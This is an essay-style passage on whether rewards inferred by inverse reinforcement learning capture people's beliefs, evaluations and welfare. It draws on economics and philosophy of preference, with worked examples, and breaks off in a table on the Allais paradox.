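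IRL can already represent an agent's beliefs through the transition probabilities in its model. Suppose an analyst models Romeo with three outcomes: death, life with Juliet and life without her. If the analyst uses the true probabilities, waiting leads to life with Juliet, so the analyst infers that Romeo ranks death above life with her. If the analyst uses the probabilities Romeo believed in, waiting leads to life without her, so the analyst infers only that he ranks death above life without her. His choice is then no evidence of how he ranks life with Juliet, because he did not think it was possible. The analyst would need other evidence, such as the risks Romeo had already taken to be with her.

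The argument from belief is therefore a serious problem only for IRL methods that assume accurate beliefs. Decancq, an economist, doubts that the problem matters much in everyday economics, where most applications take beliefs as fixed. But it matters for anyone who studies people as badly informed as Romeo or the worker with false hopes of promotion.

### Does separating beliefs from rewards settle the question?

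Clarke (2020) argues that a model that represents beliefs and rewards separately may only describe behaviour with extra labels, even though it looks like a description of a mind. He is criticising functionalism, which Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend as an account of preferences in economics. They hold that a preference is a mental state defined by what causes it and what it does, rather than by what it is made of. It could be a pattern of neurons in one person and something quite different in another.

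Clarke considers a model in which Eve's circumstances determine her utilities and beliefs, which determine her choices. Every circumstance also puts her brain into some state that leads to a choice. The analyst can group all the brain states that arise when the model assigns Aerosmith a utility of 100, and call that group "utility 100 for Aerosmith". Such groups exist for any model that gets Eve's choices right. So saying she has these utilities adds nothing to a list of circumstances and choices, unless a utility has to be more than an arbitrary group of brain states.

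One could require, for instance, that a particular region of the brain encodes each utility. The functionalist would then be making a risky claim about the brain, which functionalism was supposed to avoid. Or one could require that each utility could in principle be changed. Clarke finds this condition attractive, but points out that it commits the functionalist to saying that some intervention could give a voter any ranking of the parties, such as centrists first, neo-Nazis second and social democrats last. He considers this implausible.

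Beck defends functionalism by pointing out that a utility function that accounts for many choices rules out every mechanism that could not produce them all. That is informative, but a description of the person's dispositions rules out the same mechanisms.

An analyst using IRL can test whether rewards stay the same when beliefs change. Suppose the analyst estimates a worker's rewards while she expects a promotion, then tells her that promotions have ended. If the old rewards and her new beliefs correctly predict how often she now leaves, that is some evidence that the reward is a stable feature of her and not just part of a formula that fitted her earlier behaviour. But we would expect the same result whether the reward describes a disposition to choose or an evaluation, so the experiment cannot decide between them.

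### How much judgement is in a "total evaluation"?

Several critics think Hausman's account demands too much of people. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects it as a description of what economists mean by preferences, and argues that economists don't need to define the term explicitly. One of his objections is that people could form the evaluations Hausman describes only through an enormous amount of weighing and comparing, and that cognitive science gives no reason to think they do this.

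Hausman agrees that nobody does this, but replies that a complete and consistent ranking is an idealisation, and that calling preferences evaluations means only that they are rankings that influence choice. A total evaluation can be ill-informed or rest on a whim. Angner also points out that leading post-war economists explicitly refused to say anything about the mental side of preferences, to which Hausman answers that their practice contradicted them.

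In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma challenges the common view that decision theory explains choices by citing mental states. She describes a woman who drinks coffee on most days and tea before an important meeting. The woman's choices fit a single ranking only if the alternatives are as specific as "tea before an important meeting", and people rarely have attitudes to anything so specific. Hausman replies that records of choices are no more specific. Someone who had recorded the woman's drinks for months would still be surprised when she had tea because of a sore throat. Hausman seems right, so neither the disposition reading nor the evaluation reading gets a context-free ranking without idealising.

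Guala proposes a position between the two, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and committees, animals and robots can have them as well as people. Hausman accepts this and limits his own account to human preferences. That restriction matters for IRL because its methods apply equally well to things that make no judgments, such as Krishnamurthy's radar. A good fit is therefore not evidence of an evaluation. An analyst who thinks a person's reward expresses an evaluation must be relying on something else known about people.

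Hausman's answers make his account easier to defend but bring it much closer to the dispositional view. If an evaluation is just a ranking that determines choice when combined with beliefs, it differs from Guala's belief-dependent disposition mainly in having a mental state behind it. Hausman more or less says this himself when he writes that claiming he would choose toast over bran flakes attributes to him a disposition to choose the toast if he believed he had the choice. He counts that disposition as a mental preference.

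In Hausman's account, everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the person's preferences. When a man scrolls on his phone at midnight, the pull of the phone influences his choice, so his total ranking at that moment puts scrolling above sleep, even though he sincerely says that sleep would be better. An analyst could therefore follow Hausman in rejecting the behavioural view and still learn nothing about which of the two the man judges to be better.

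Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, discusses an example from Sen, who lowers the window shade on a plane so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game. Hausman thinks Sen preferred to lower it, once we include his acceptance of the rules of courtesy. Lehtinen finds this implausible as a description of Sen's attitude, but accepts that economists have good reasons to use such an inclusive notion of preference. If preferences include all of a person's motives, and the analyst knows her beliefs and constraints reasonably well, her choices are reliable evidence of her preferences.

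The same inclusiveness prevents Hausman's total ranking from describing weakness of will, which requires choices to depart from the ranking. An IRL model can allow this through its planner. For example, the model of the woman who gives in to doughnuts assigns a higher reward to the vegetarian café and uses a planner that sometimes fails to get her there. The reward in such a model can represent a judgement that sleep is better than scrolling, which Hausman's total ranking cannot. But as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the woman's behaviour alone does not justify choosing that planner.

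### Two tests

Rewards A and B in the job example fit the same record but predict different behaviour if the new firm stops hiring. They therefore describe different dispositions, and on the dispositional view at most one of them is true of the person in the example. The record doesn't contain enough data to tell which, and on either reading one would run the same experiment to find out. So the fact that many rewards fit the same choices is not in itself a reason to treat rewards as evaluations.

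The dispositional view has more trouble with things people can never influence, such as the rain the worker dislikes. One could say that she would stop the rain if she had a machine to do it, but a person with power over the weather might have quite different concerns. Clarke therefore excludes hypothetical circumstances in which the person's everyday preferences would differ from her actual ones. As he admits, this means he cannot define even his technical notion of preference entirely in terms of choice. The analyst must already know something about the person's preferences to decide which hypothetical choices count.

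A harder test is to compare a planner and reward with the pair formed by negating both, since the two pairs predict the same behavior. A chess player who usually wins could be a good player trying to win or a terrible one trying to lose, and we can't tell which by changing the rules, the opponents or the prizes.

On the dispositional view, the two accounts are different notations for the same dispositions, and the analyst can adopt the convention that a reward is whatever the person's behaviour tends to increase. That convention is good enough for predicting her moves but not for helping her, because a friend who wanted to help would give her better advice if one account were true and worse advice if the other were. If there is a fact about what she wants, it must be about something other than how she would choose.

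Clarke (2020) describes what such a fact might be, although he does not apply the idea to this problem. A functionalist can define utility by its effects on emotions as well as on choices. If Eve has a high utility for Aerosmith, she gets excited when she hears the band. If she expects to hear it and doesn't, she is disappointed, her mouth droops and her heart slows. By this definition, a chess player who is miserable after every defeat wanted to win.

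Her misery is also behaviour, so a sufficiently contrived planner could turn a desire to lose into tears at losing. The definition excludes that planner because a state would not count as a desire if fulfilling it made people miserable. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though few people would dispute it. Clarke warns, however, that common sense does not settle which effects are essential to a desire, and a stoical player may show no disappointment at losing.

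Beck uses emotions as evidence in a less extreme case, again borrowed from Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but thinks nobody else will contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if he expected others to. Because the two men differ in what they would do, a dispositional account can also distinguish them and use the regret as evidence. The chess player's emotions, however, have to be part of what makes it true that she wants to win, rather than evidence of some further disposition to choose.

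### Why Miriam gets vaccinated

Even if a reward can describe an evaluation, an analyst still has to ask what the person is evaluating. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx argues that IRL recovers a person's overall valuation of an outcome, including everything she expects to follow from it, rather than her reward function.

In the main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An IRL algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she values it only because it makes flu less likely. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome o is

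V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, in the person's view, to the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam thinks that the vaccination will cut her risk of flu from 20 to 5 per cent, and that flu has a value of −10 compared with staying well. The impact is then 0.15 × 10, or 1.5. If the injection itself has a value of −0.3 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her overall. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to bother.

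De Font-Reaulx argues that knowing why people value things would help AI systems predict their attitudes to things they have never encountered. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if we have never seen him avoid one, because a scorpion would threaten his health, which we can assume he values. An ordinary utility function doesn't support this kind of reasoning. It records how much someone values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu.

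The criticism is fair for methods that treat each choice as a one-off and assign a single number to each option. It is too strong as a claim about IRL in general, because a Markov decision process already distinguishes the reward of an action from its action value. Whether the algorithm separates them correctly is the identification problem again. Suppose Miriam follows the softmax rule and we ignore discounting. Her choices then fit both of these accounts:

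| | She likes being vaccinated | She wants to avoid flu |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the vaccination, compared with skipping it | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Reward for having flu, compared with staying well | 0 | −10 |
| Chance that she gets vaccinated | 77% | 77% |
| Chance if the vaccine gives no protection | 77% | 43% |

The two sets of rewards differ only by reward shaping, with a Φ of −10 for having flu, plus a constant. An analyst could therefore tell them apart from Miriam's choice in a year when she knows the vaccine does not match the virus. An anchor, such as a reliable figure for how much she minds the injection, would also separate them. De Font-Reaulx is right that a careless analyst will mistake Miriam's overall valuation for her reward. But the mistake comes from lacking the data or assumptions to distinguish the two, not from using IRL.

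The analyst also needs to include a state for having flu in the model, and to know how much Miriam thinks the vaccine helps. If the model ends with the injection, the reward inferred for the injection includes all the benefits she expects from it. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that models of how a person expects the world to work could supply the missing structure.

A deeper part of the criticism still holds, because even a perfectly identified r need not be a reward in de Font-Reaulx's sense. De Font-Reaulx uses "reward" for a basic psychological response to experiences as good or bad, from which the brain calculates the value of everything else. Miriam may dislike flu because it hurts, or because it makes her miss work and lose wages she needs. A model that includes flu but not wages will count the lost wages as part of the reward for flu. So whether something counts as a reward or a consequence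 depends partly on which states the analyst includes. The rewards in an IRL model may be a person's most basic reasons for acting within that model, but she may have further reasons for valuing those things.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

AI developers often collect data by asking annotators to watch two short clips of an agent doing a task and say which is better. The answers look like a clear case of evaluation, but it is not obvious what they evaluate. Developers have usually assumed that the annotator adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the softmax rule to the totals. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge the quality of the agent's decisions. They measured this by regret, which is how much the agent loses over the clip compared with acting as well as possible from where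 the clip starts.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of 50 for reaching its destination, loses 1 for each move and gains 1 for each coin it picks up. In one clip, it makes three moves straight towards the destination but doesn't reach it. In the other, it starts equally far away and makes three moves in the wrong direction, picking up a coin each time.

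| | Towards the destination | Away, collecting coins |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −3 | 0 |
| Extra moves still needed after the clip | 0 | 6 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

Under the softmax rule, an annotator who adds up rewards will choose the coins 95 per cent of the time, and one who judges decisions will choose the direct route equally often.

Knox and colleagues tested the assumptions with a simple delivery game of this kind. They taught people the rules and rewards, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's total reward and regret, and they found that regret better predicted the answers. When they learned a reward function from the answers, assuming that people had compared regret also produced policies that performed better by the game's actual rewards. But the participants knew the game well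 enough to recognise a good move. An annotator who doesn't know what the agent should have done cannot judge its regret, and may go by what happens in the clip.

In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues asked what happens when people judge decisions but the developer assumes that they add up rewards. The developer's "reward function" then approximates the optimal advantage:

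A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. It equals the true reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. This is a form of reward shaping, so it leads to the same best policy in the same environment. Knox and colleagues found that mistaking the advantage for a reward is fairly harmless if the developer avoids one particular pitfall, which helps to explain why the usual assumption works well in practice.

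Treating an advantage as a reward could do more harm if the environment changes. Under the softmax rule with the soft Q, the log of a choice probability is also Q(s,a) − V(s), so reward A in the job example is an advantage function of the same type. Reward A predicted that the worker would go on applying to a firm that had stopped hiring. An annotator's approval of Miriam's vaccination may be sincere and well informed, but it is a judgement about getting vaccinated when the vaccine works. A program that treats this judgement as a reward for the injection will keep recommending the injection in a year when the vaccine does not work.

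## When does an inferred preference show what is good for a person?

Suppose an analyst has recovered a woman's evaluative ranking exactly, with no errors about her beliefs, options or lapses. Someone who wants to benefit her, such as an official or the designer of a software assistant, still needs a reason to think that what she ranks higher is better for her. She may rank an option higher because she cares more about her children than about herself, or because she misjudges what life abroad would be like.

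### Preference as welfare and preference as evidence

On the constitutive view, for a person's life to go well means that she gets what she prefers. Hausman (2022) explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that economists liked this view because it let them leave the question of what makes people better or worse off to the people themselves.

The preference-satisfaction view has trouble with preferences about distant things. A man in Norway who would rather no hurricane struck Puerto Rico gets what he wants in a year without one, but it is hard to see how this makes his own life better. A defender can reply that only some preferences count, such as those about the person's own life or those she would have if well informed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends a view of the second kind.

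Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, but keep most of welfare economics. They argue that preferences are evidence of welfare, and that this evidence is good when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Economists can then use preferences to assess welfare without first settling what welfare is.

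### Testing the conditions

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, states Hausman's conditions. The person must have true beliefs about her options, judge competently what is good for her, and choose with the aim of benefiting herself.

The worker who stays for a promotion that her firm has quietly abolished doesn't meet the condition about beliefs, so her decision to stay is bad evidence of what is good for her. Her inferred rewards may still be good evidence, because an analyst who allows for her false belief can use them to work out that she should leave.

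Competence is harder to check. A sixteen-year-old may start smoking with accurate information about prices and disease but without knowing what a craving feels like. In 2002, Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts to price a dose of a heroin substitute that they would receive at a fixed future time, using real money and real drugs. Addicts who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate a craving they do not currently have, and that a teenager might do so too. The prices alone do not show which group misjudged, since the addicts who were going without could have been overestimating their future craving.

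Hersch gives the example of a slightly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, a choice that isn't self-interested. An IRL program trained on many such choices by her would assign giving a higher reward than eating, which correctly describes what she cares about. But a program that treated this reward as a measure of her welfare would take away her lunch every day and count that as a benefit to her.

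Even when a person is self-interested, well informed and competent, their choices show which option on a menu they prefer, but not how having the menu affects them. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a woman who always shares when she can. She would make the same choices whether she enjoys giving or gives only because refusing would make her feel guilty, but in the second case she would be happier if nobody gave her the chance to share.

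Asking a person to choose between menus, the sets of options she will later choose from, need not show what is good for her. A man who scrolls on his phone at midnight might sleep better with no phone in the house, yet never lock it away because that would mean admitting he can't resist it. Kőszegi and Rabin give an extreme example. Someone could always choose cake over a painful death and still be best off if death were her only option, provided that what she hates is dying when she could have avoided it. Her choices can't refute this hypothesis, because giving her a choice removes the situation she supposedly likes. Everyone rejects it on common sense, so even orthodox welfare economics relies on more than choices.

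Hausman acknowledges that economists have to check the conditions against common-sense claims he calls platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off and enjoyment makes them better off. This raises the worry that anyone who has the platitudes doesn't need the choices. Hersch suggests a charitable reading, on which economists use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. There is no platitude about whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, but parents who generally buy children's clothes sensibly are probably good judges of that too.

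This approach is reasonable, though it depends on judging which situations are similar. Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are either reliable enough evidence of well-being or the best evidence we have.

### Removing the mistakes

When the conditions fail, Hausman recommends purifying people's preferences of mistakes and distortions. Many behavioural economists similarly estimate a model in which biases make a person's choices depart from her preferences, then remove the biases and treat the remaining preferences as the guide to her welfare.

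Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a medical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about gambles with his health. The analyst fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains. The analyst then replaces those distortions with neutral values and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility under the corrected model.

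IRL with a model of temptation works in the same way. A program infers that the woman who went into the doughnut shop preferred the vegetarian café, removes the part of the planner that made her give in to temptation, and directs her to the café.

Infante and colleagues object that psychologists can explain why choices vary without showing which of them is wrong. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what price they would sell it. Both groups could go home with the same mug or the same money, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12.

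A standard explanation for the gap is that losing a mug feels worse than gaining one feels good. An analyst could say that sellers multiply the mug's value by about 2.3, set that multiplier to 1, and conclude that the mug is worth $3.12 to everyone. But this assumes that the sellers were mistaken. The choosers may instead have failed to imagine how much they would like the mug once they owned it, in which case its value is $7.12.

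Mistakes are easier to identify when the options differ only in price. For example, energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers don't pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking how customers see them. We have no such ranking for a choice between a mug and money.

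### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Asking what a person would choose if they reasoned perfectly might settle the harder cases. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea by imagining two people. Joe is an ordinary man who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations.

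SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts determined which was better overall, he could work it out, but nobody has shown that they always do. If they don't, and he takes whatever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, as Joe does, his choice depends on the display even though he has made no mistake in reasoning.

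If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap with an arbitrary preference, and the cafeteria's manager could not discover that preference from Joe's behaviour. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as a rational agent with a complete ranking, trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent forms its ranking.

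Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman also denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, so he need not believe that Joe has a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

Another reply distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without assuming a perfectly rational inner agent. The analyst only has to ask which coherent set of preferences best fits the attitudes the patient already has.

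This answers the charge of bad psychology but does not remove the gaps. A value of $3.12 for everyone is coherent, and so is $7.12, so coherence alone doesn't tell the analyst which student to correct. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles economists use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some economists require the ranking that matters for welfare to be the same in every context, while others give priority to consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that the consumer's own choices have authority. It is hard to keep both principles when a person's choices change with the display.

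### A gambler who reveals her mistake

A person's choices can show that she is mistaken when the mistake is about a matter of fact. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who bets on a fair coin. In the table, (85, 120) means she wins $85 on heads and $120 on tails.

| Flips she has just seen | Bet she chooses | Bet she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | (120, 90) | (85, 120) |
| None | (90, 120) | (120, 85) |
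| Three heads | (85, 120) | (120, 90) |
| Three tails | (120, 85) | (90, 120) |

After three heads, she turns down an even chance of $120 or $90 for an even chance of $120 or $85, where the second bet pays $120 on tails. If she wants more money, and money is worth the same to her on heads as on tails, she must wrongly think tails is more likely. After three tails, she thinks heads is more likely. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side of a coin becomes more likely when it has not come up lately.

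Once the analyst knows about the fallacy, other choices make sense. After three heads, the woman chooses a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If her beliefs were correct, she would be giving up a piece of fruit for nothing. But she expects tails, so she is giving it up for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, which shows that she prefers oranges to apples.

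Her choice also puts a lower limit on how much more she values oranges. Let a and o be the values of an apple and an orange to her. If she gives tails a probability of 0.6, and each additional apple or orange is worth as much to her as the one before, then 0.4 × 4a + 0.6 × 4o must exceed 0.4 × 5o + 0.6 × 5a, so an orange must be worth more than three and a half apples.

The analyst can also say what would be good for her when she would choose something else. Suppose fair coin A has just landed heads three times, and she can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. On a new fair coin, B, the first bet pays $120 on heads and $89 on tails, and the second pays $84 on heads and $120 on tails. She picks the second bet on coin A, which wins her $102.50 on average, and the first bet on coin B, which wins her $104.50. But if she gives tails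 on coin A a probability of 0.6, she expects to win $106 with it, so she will pick coin A if she can choose the coin, even though she would win $2 more on average with coin B.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) turn this into a general method. The analyst makes a minimal assumption about what the person wants, uses her bets to infer what she believes, and compares those beliefs with the facts. If the beliefs don't match the facts, the analyst looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour in other situations.

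A small lottery can measure exactly how likely she thinks the coin is to land tails. She names a number q between 0 and 1, and a computer draws a number r at random from the same range. If r is below q, she gets a bet on tails, which pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails. Otherwise she gets a bet on heads, which pays $1 with probability r if the coin lands heads. If she thinks tails has probability p, she expects the bet on tails to win with probability p(1 − r) and the bet on heads to win with probability (1 − p)r. The first is larger exactly when r is below p, so her best answer is p. In the paper's example, someone who believes the gambler's fallacy names 0.5 before any flips and 0.55 after six heads.

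The woman's bets can't rule out that she just enjoys winning on tails after a run of heads. The claim that she doesn't is a normative assumption about her planner. It is easy to accept, though, and the gambler's fallacy predicts much more of her behaviour than an unusual taste for such wins does.

The method also applies to people's beliefs about their own future choices. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who bets on whether she will later order a starter or a main course. She bets on the starter when she is full and on the main course when she is hungry, but her choice of dish depends only on how hungry she is when she orders. Her lost bets show that she misjudges how her appetite will change.

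The man with the phone could bet at ten each evening on when he will put it down, for a sum too small to change what he does. Repeated losses would show that he misjudges his own behavior, but not that the extra scrolling was bad for him, because no fact comparable to a coin's fairness determines how long he ought to scroll.

### Turning rewards into money

Economists often want to know how large a benefit is, as well as who gets it. For the logit model, the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* give the expected consumer surplus from a set of options as

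surplus = (1/m) × log Σⱼ exp Vⱼ + C

Here Vⱼ is the part of option j's value that the analyst can model, and m is the marginal utility of income, the value that one more dollar adds. The log-sum is the average value of the best option, as in the soft Bellman equation, and dividing by m converts it into dollars. Nobody can observe the constant C, but it cancels when we compare two situations.

Suppose a commuter can take the bus or the train, and at current fares both have a V of 0, so she takes each half the time. Her choices at other fares imply that m is 0.5. The railway then cuts its fare by $2, which raises V for the train to 1. She now takes the train 73 per cent of the time, and her gain per trip is

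(log(e⁰ + e¹) − log(e⁰ + e⁰)) / 0.5 = (1.313 − 0.693) / 0.5 = $1.24

A dollar of this comes from the half of her trips that she would have made by train anyway, on which she saves $2. The other 24 cents comes from trips on which she switches to the train, and she gains less than $2 on each of those because she had some reason to prefer the bus.

That interpretation assumes that hidden payoffs cause the randomness. If the commuter instead cares only about V and takes the bus by mistake, she gains the full $2 on every train trip, or an average of $1.46 across all trips.

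The calculation also assumes that the bus is as good as before, because her choices reveal only the difference between the two options. In *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, McFadden (2017) addresses this by assuming that the change doesn't affect some alternatives, usually including buying nothing. These alternatives serve the same purpose as an anchor action.

McFadden traces the idea of measuring welfare in money to Jules Dupuit, who in 1844 calculated what a bridge was worth to the people who crossed it. Later economists proposed several measures, and McFadden shows that all of them divide the same difference in utility by the marginal utility of income, evaluated at different points. If a rent increase lowers a tenant's utility by 10 units, and a dollar is worth 0.01 units to her before the increase and 0.0125 after it, her loss is $1,000 by one measure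 and $800 by another. The choice of measure hardly matters for small changes. For redressing past harm and for hypothetical compensation, McFadden recommends using the value of a dollar in the situation as it is, without the change under study.

Measuring welfare in money cannot correct for a consumer's false beliefs. McFadden gives the example of video streaming services that share customers' information without permission. A subscriber who doesn't know about the sharing keeps subscribing, so her demand doesn't reflect the loss. McFadden therefore separates decision utility, which explains what people buy, from experienced utility, which depends on what they actually get. To estimate the harm, an economist needs to infer how much the subscriber values privacy from a choice in which she knew whether she was getting it.

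### Comparing one person with another

A town can build either a library or a sports hall. When choosing where to spend an afternoon, Ana picks the library 95 per cent of the time and Ben picks the sports hall 73 per cent of the time. Under the softmax rule, the library is worth 2.9 more than the hall to Ana, and the hall is worth 1 more than the library to Ben. The town can't simply add up these values to decide that it should build the library.

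The trouble lies in the unit. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, writes the logit probabilities with a scale μ that multiplies every value:

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

If V is a weighted sum of features with weights θₖ, only the products μθₖ affect the probabilities. Researchers therefore can't estimate μ separately from the weights, and they normally set it to 1. A large μ means the hidden payoffs are small, so setting μ to 1 for everyone measures each person's values in units of that person's own hidden payoffs.

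The unit in which a fitted reward is measured doesn't matter for a single person, but Ana's unit may differ from Ben's. If Ben's hidden payoffs are four times as large as Ana's, his preference for the hall is worth 4 in her units, and the town should build the hall. A program that adds up fitted rewards gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more.

Dividing by the marginal utility of income removes the scale, because μ multiplies both the value of the library and the value of a dollar. Suppose a $1 increase in an entrance fee lowers the value of a visit by 0.3 for Ana and 0.05 for Ben. Then Ana would pay about $10 to have the library instead of the hall, and Ben would pay $20 to have the hall instead of the library, so the hall has the higher total value in dollars.

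But Ben may be willing to pay more because he is rich and $20 means little to him. Their choices could not show whether this is the reason, because Ben would behave exactly as before if we multiplied all of his rewards, his hidden payoffs and the value he puts on a dollar by ten. To compare Ana's gain with Ben's loss, the town needs a further assumption, for instance that a dollar does equal good to people with equal incomes.

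Economists who add up dollars make such an assumption even if they don't mention it. McFadden notes that most practical calculations tacitly ignore any social welfare lost when some consumers receive the wrong amount of compensation. The finding that most Danes would gain from a different car tax avoids this problem because it only compares each person's own situation under the two taxes, but it doesn't show whether the winners gain more than the losers lose.

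AI developers face the same difficulty when they fit one reward function to many annotators. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, the softmax rule gives A a reward 0.4 higher than B's. The gap would be the same even if the 60 hardly cared and the other 40 found A offensive.

### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think problems arise even with a single person. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or dignity, and that a reward function represents the resulting preferences without their meaning. It also puts everything on one scale, though some of a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. And expected utility theory covers how a rational agent should pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

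Suppose Nadia is choosing between a job in an orchestra and one in a law firm. She doesn't think either is better, but they don't seem equally good to her either, because a $3,000 raise at the law firm wouldn't make her prefer it. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one should make her prefer it.

A standard softmax model has difficulty fitting her choices between the orchestra and the law firm. When two law jobs differ only by $3,000 in salary, she takes the better-paid one 99 per cent of the time, so the model gives the extra $3,000 a value of 4.6 units of utility (the natural log of 99). If she was equally likely to choose the orchestra or the firm, the model predicts that she will choose the firm 99 per cent of the time once it pays $3,000 more. If her choices stay close to even, the model is wrong.

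An analyst could make the model fit her choices by supposing that the appeal of law as a whole varies greatly from day to day, so her choices do not prove that her values are incommensurable. But this would explain her choices by changing moods, when she may have two good reasons and no common scale for weighing them. SuperReasoner has the same kind of trouble with cake and fruit. If a person's values leave some pairs of options unranked, removing her mistakes will not produce a complete ranking.

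Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such people with partial rankings or several utilities at once. Because a person's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, they also propose that a general-purpose AI assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. In their view, the people the assistant affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

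The best defence of preference-based methods begins with the risks of setting preferences aside. Anyone who does so has to decide what is good for other people by some other standard, and may get it wrong or just impose a personal taste. Kőszegi and Rabin make this point about their own method. A researcher using it can conclude that a woman chose badly, but only by the goals inferred from her behaviour, and the method usually rules out none of her options in advance.

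Defenders can also accept much of the criticism. On the evidential view, preferences don't have to capture everything that matters about a life, so they can leave out what kindness means. A preference-based method doesn't need a complete ranking either, as Bernheim and Rangel's relation shows. The people who negotiate standards for an assistant will presumably rely on their preferences about how assistants should behave.

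Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Recommending a route is one such task, since most drivers will give up some scenery to save ten minutes. The critique is much more damaging to a program that fits one number to each of Nadia's options and then advises her on her career.

### Learning several values at once

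*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), keeps a person's values apart. The method starts from a list of named values that matter in some setting and learns two things. One is what each value means there, in the form of a separate reward function that measures how well an action accords with it. The other is how much weight each agent gives to each value. An agent's overall reward is then

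r(s,a) = w₁r₁(s,a) + w₂r₂(s,a) + …

where the functions rᵢ express the meanings of the values and the weights wᵢ belong to the agent. Two people can agree on what safety is and disagree about how much it matters, and the result can explain a decision in terms that both would recognise.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated the method in two simulations. In one, which involves firefighters, the meanings of the values were especially hard to learn. In the other, drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. For example, if the fastest road is usually also the safest, a driver who cares only about speed and one who cares only about safety will mostly take the same roads.

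Simulated agents value whatever their designers specify, so these tests evaluate the algorithms but don't show whether people weigh values this way. The weighted sum also brings back the common scale, because it ranks every pair of options. An analyst who doubted that Nadia had such weights could keep the values separate and call one option better for her only when it was better on every value.

### Evidence beyond choice

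Stated reasons are most useful for checking the condition that choices are self-interested. The woman who always shares can say whether she does it gladly or out of guilt, which her choices could not show. Such explanations can add to the evidence from choices, as in Liscio and colleagues' energy survey, but people may give a flattering reason instead of the true one.

Considered judgements bear on which choices were mistakes. In a famous problem devised by Maurice Allais, the statistician Leonard Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violated his own axioms. Infante and colleagues describe how he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

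| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
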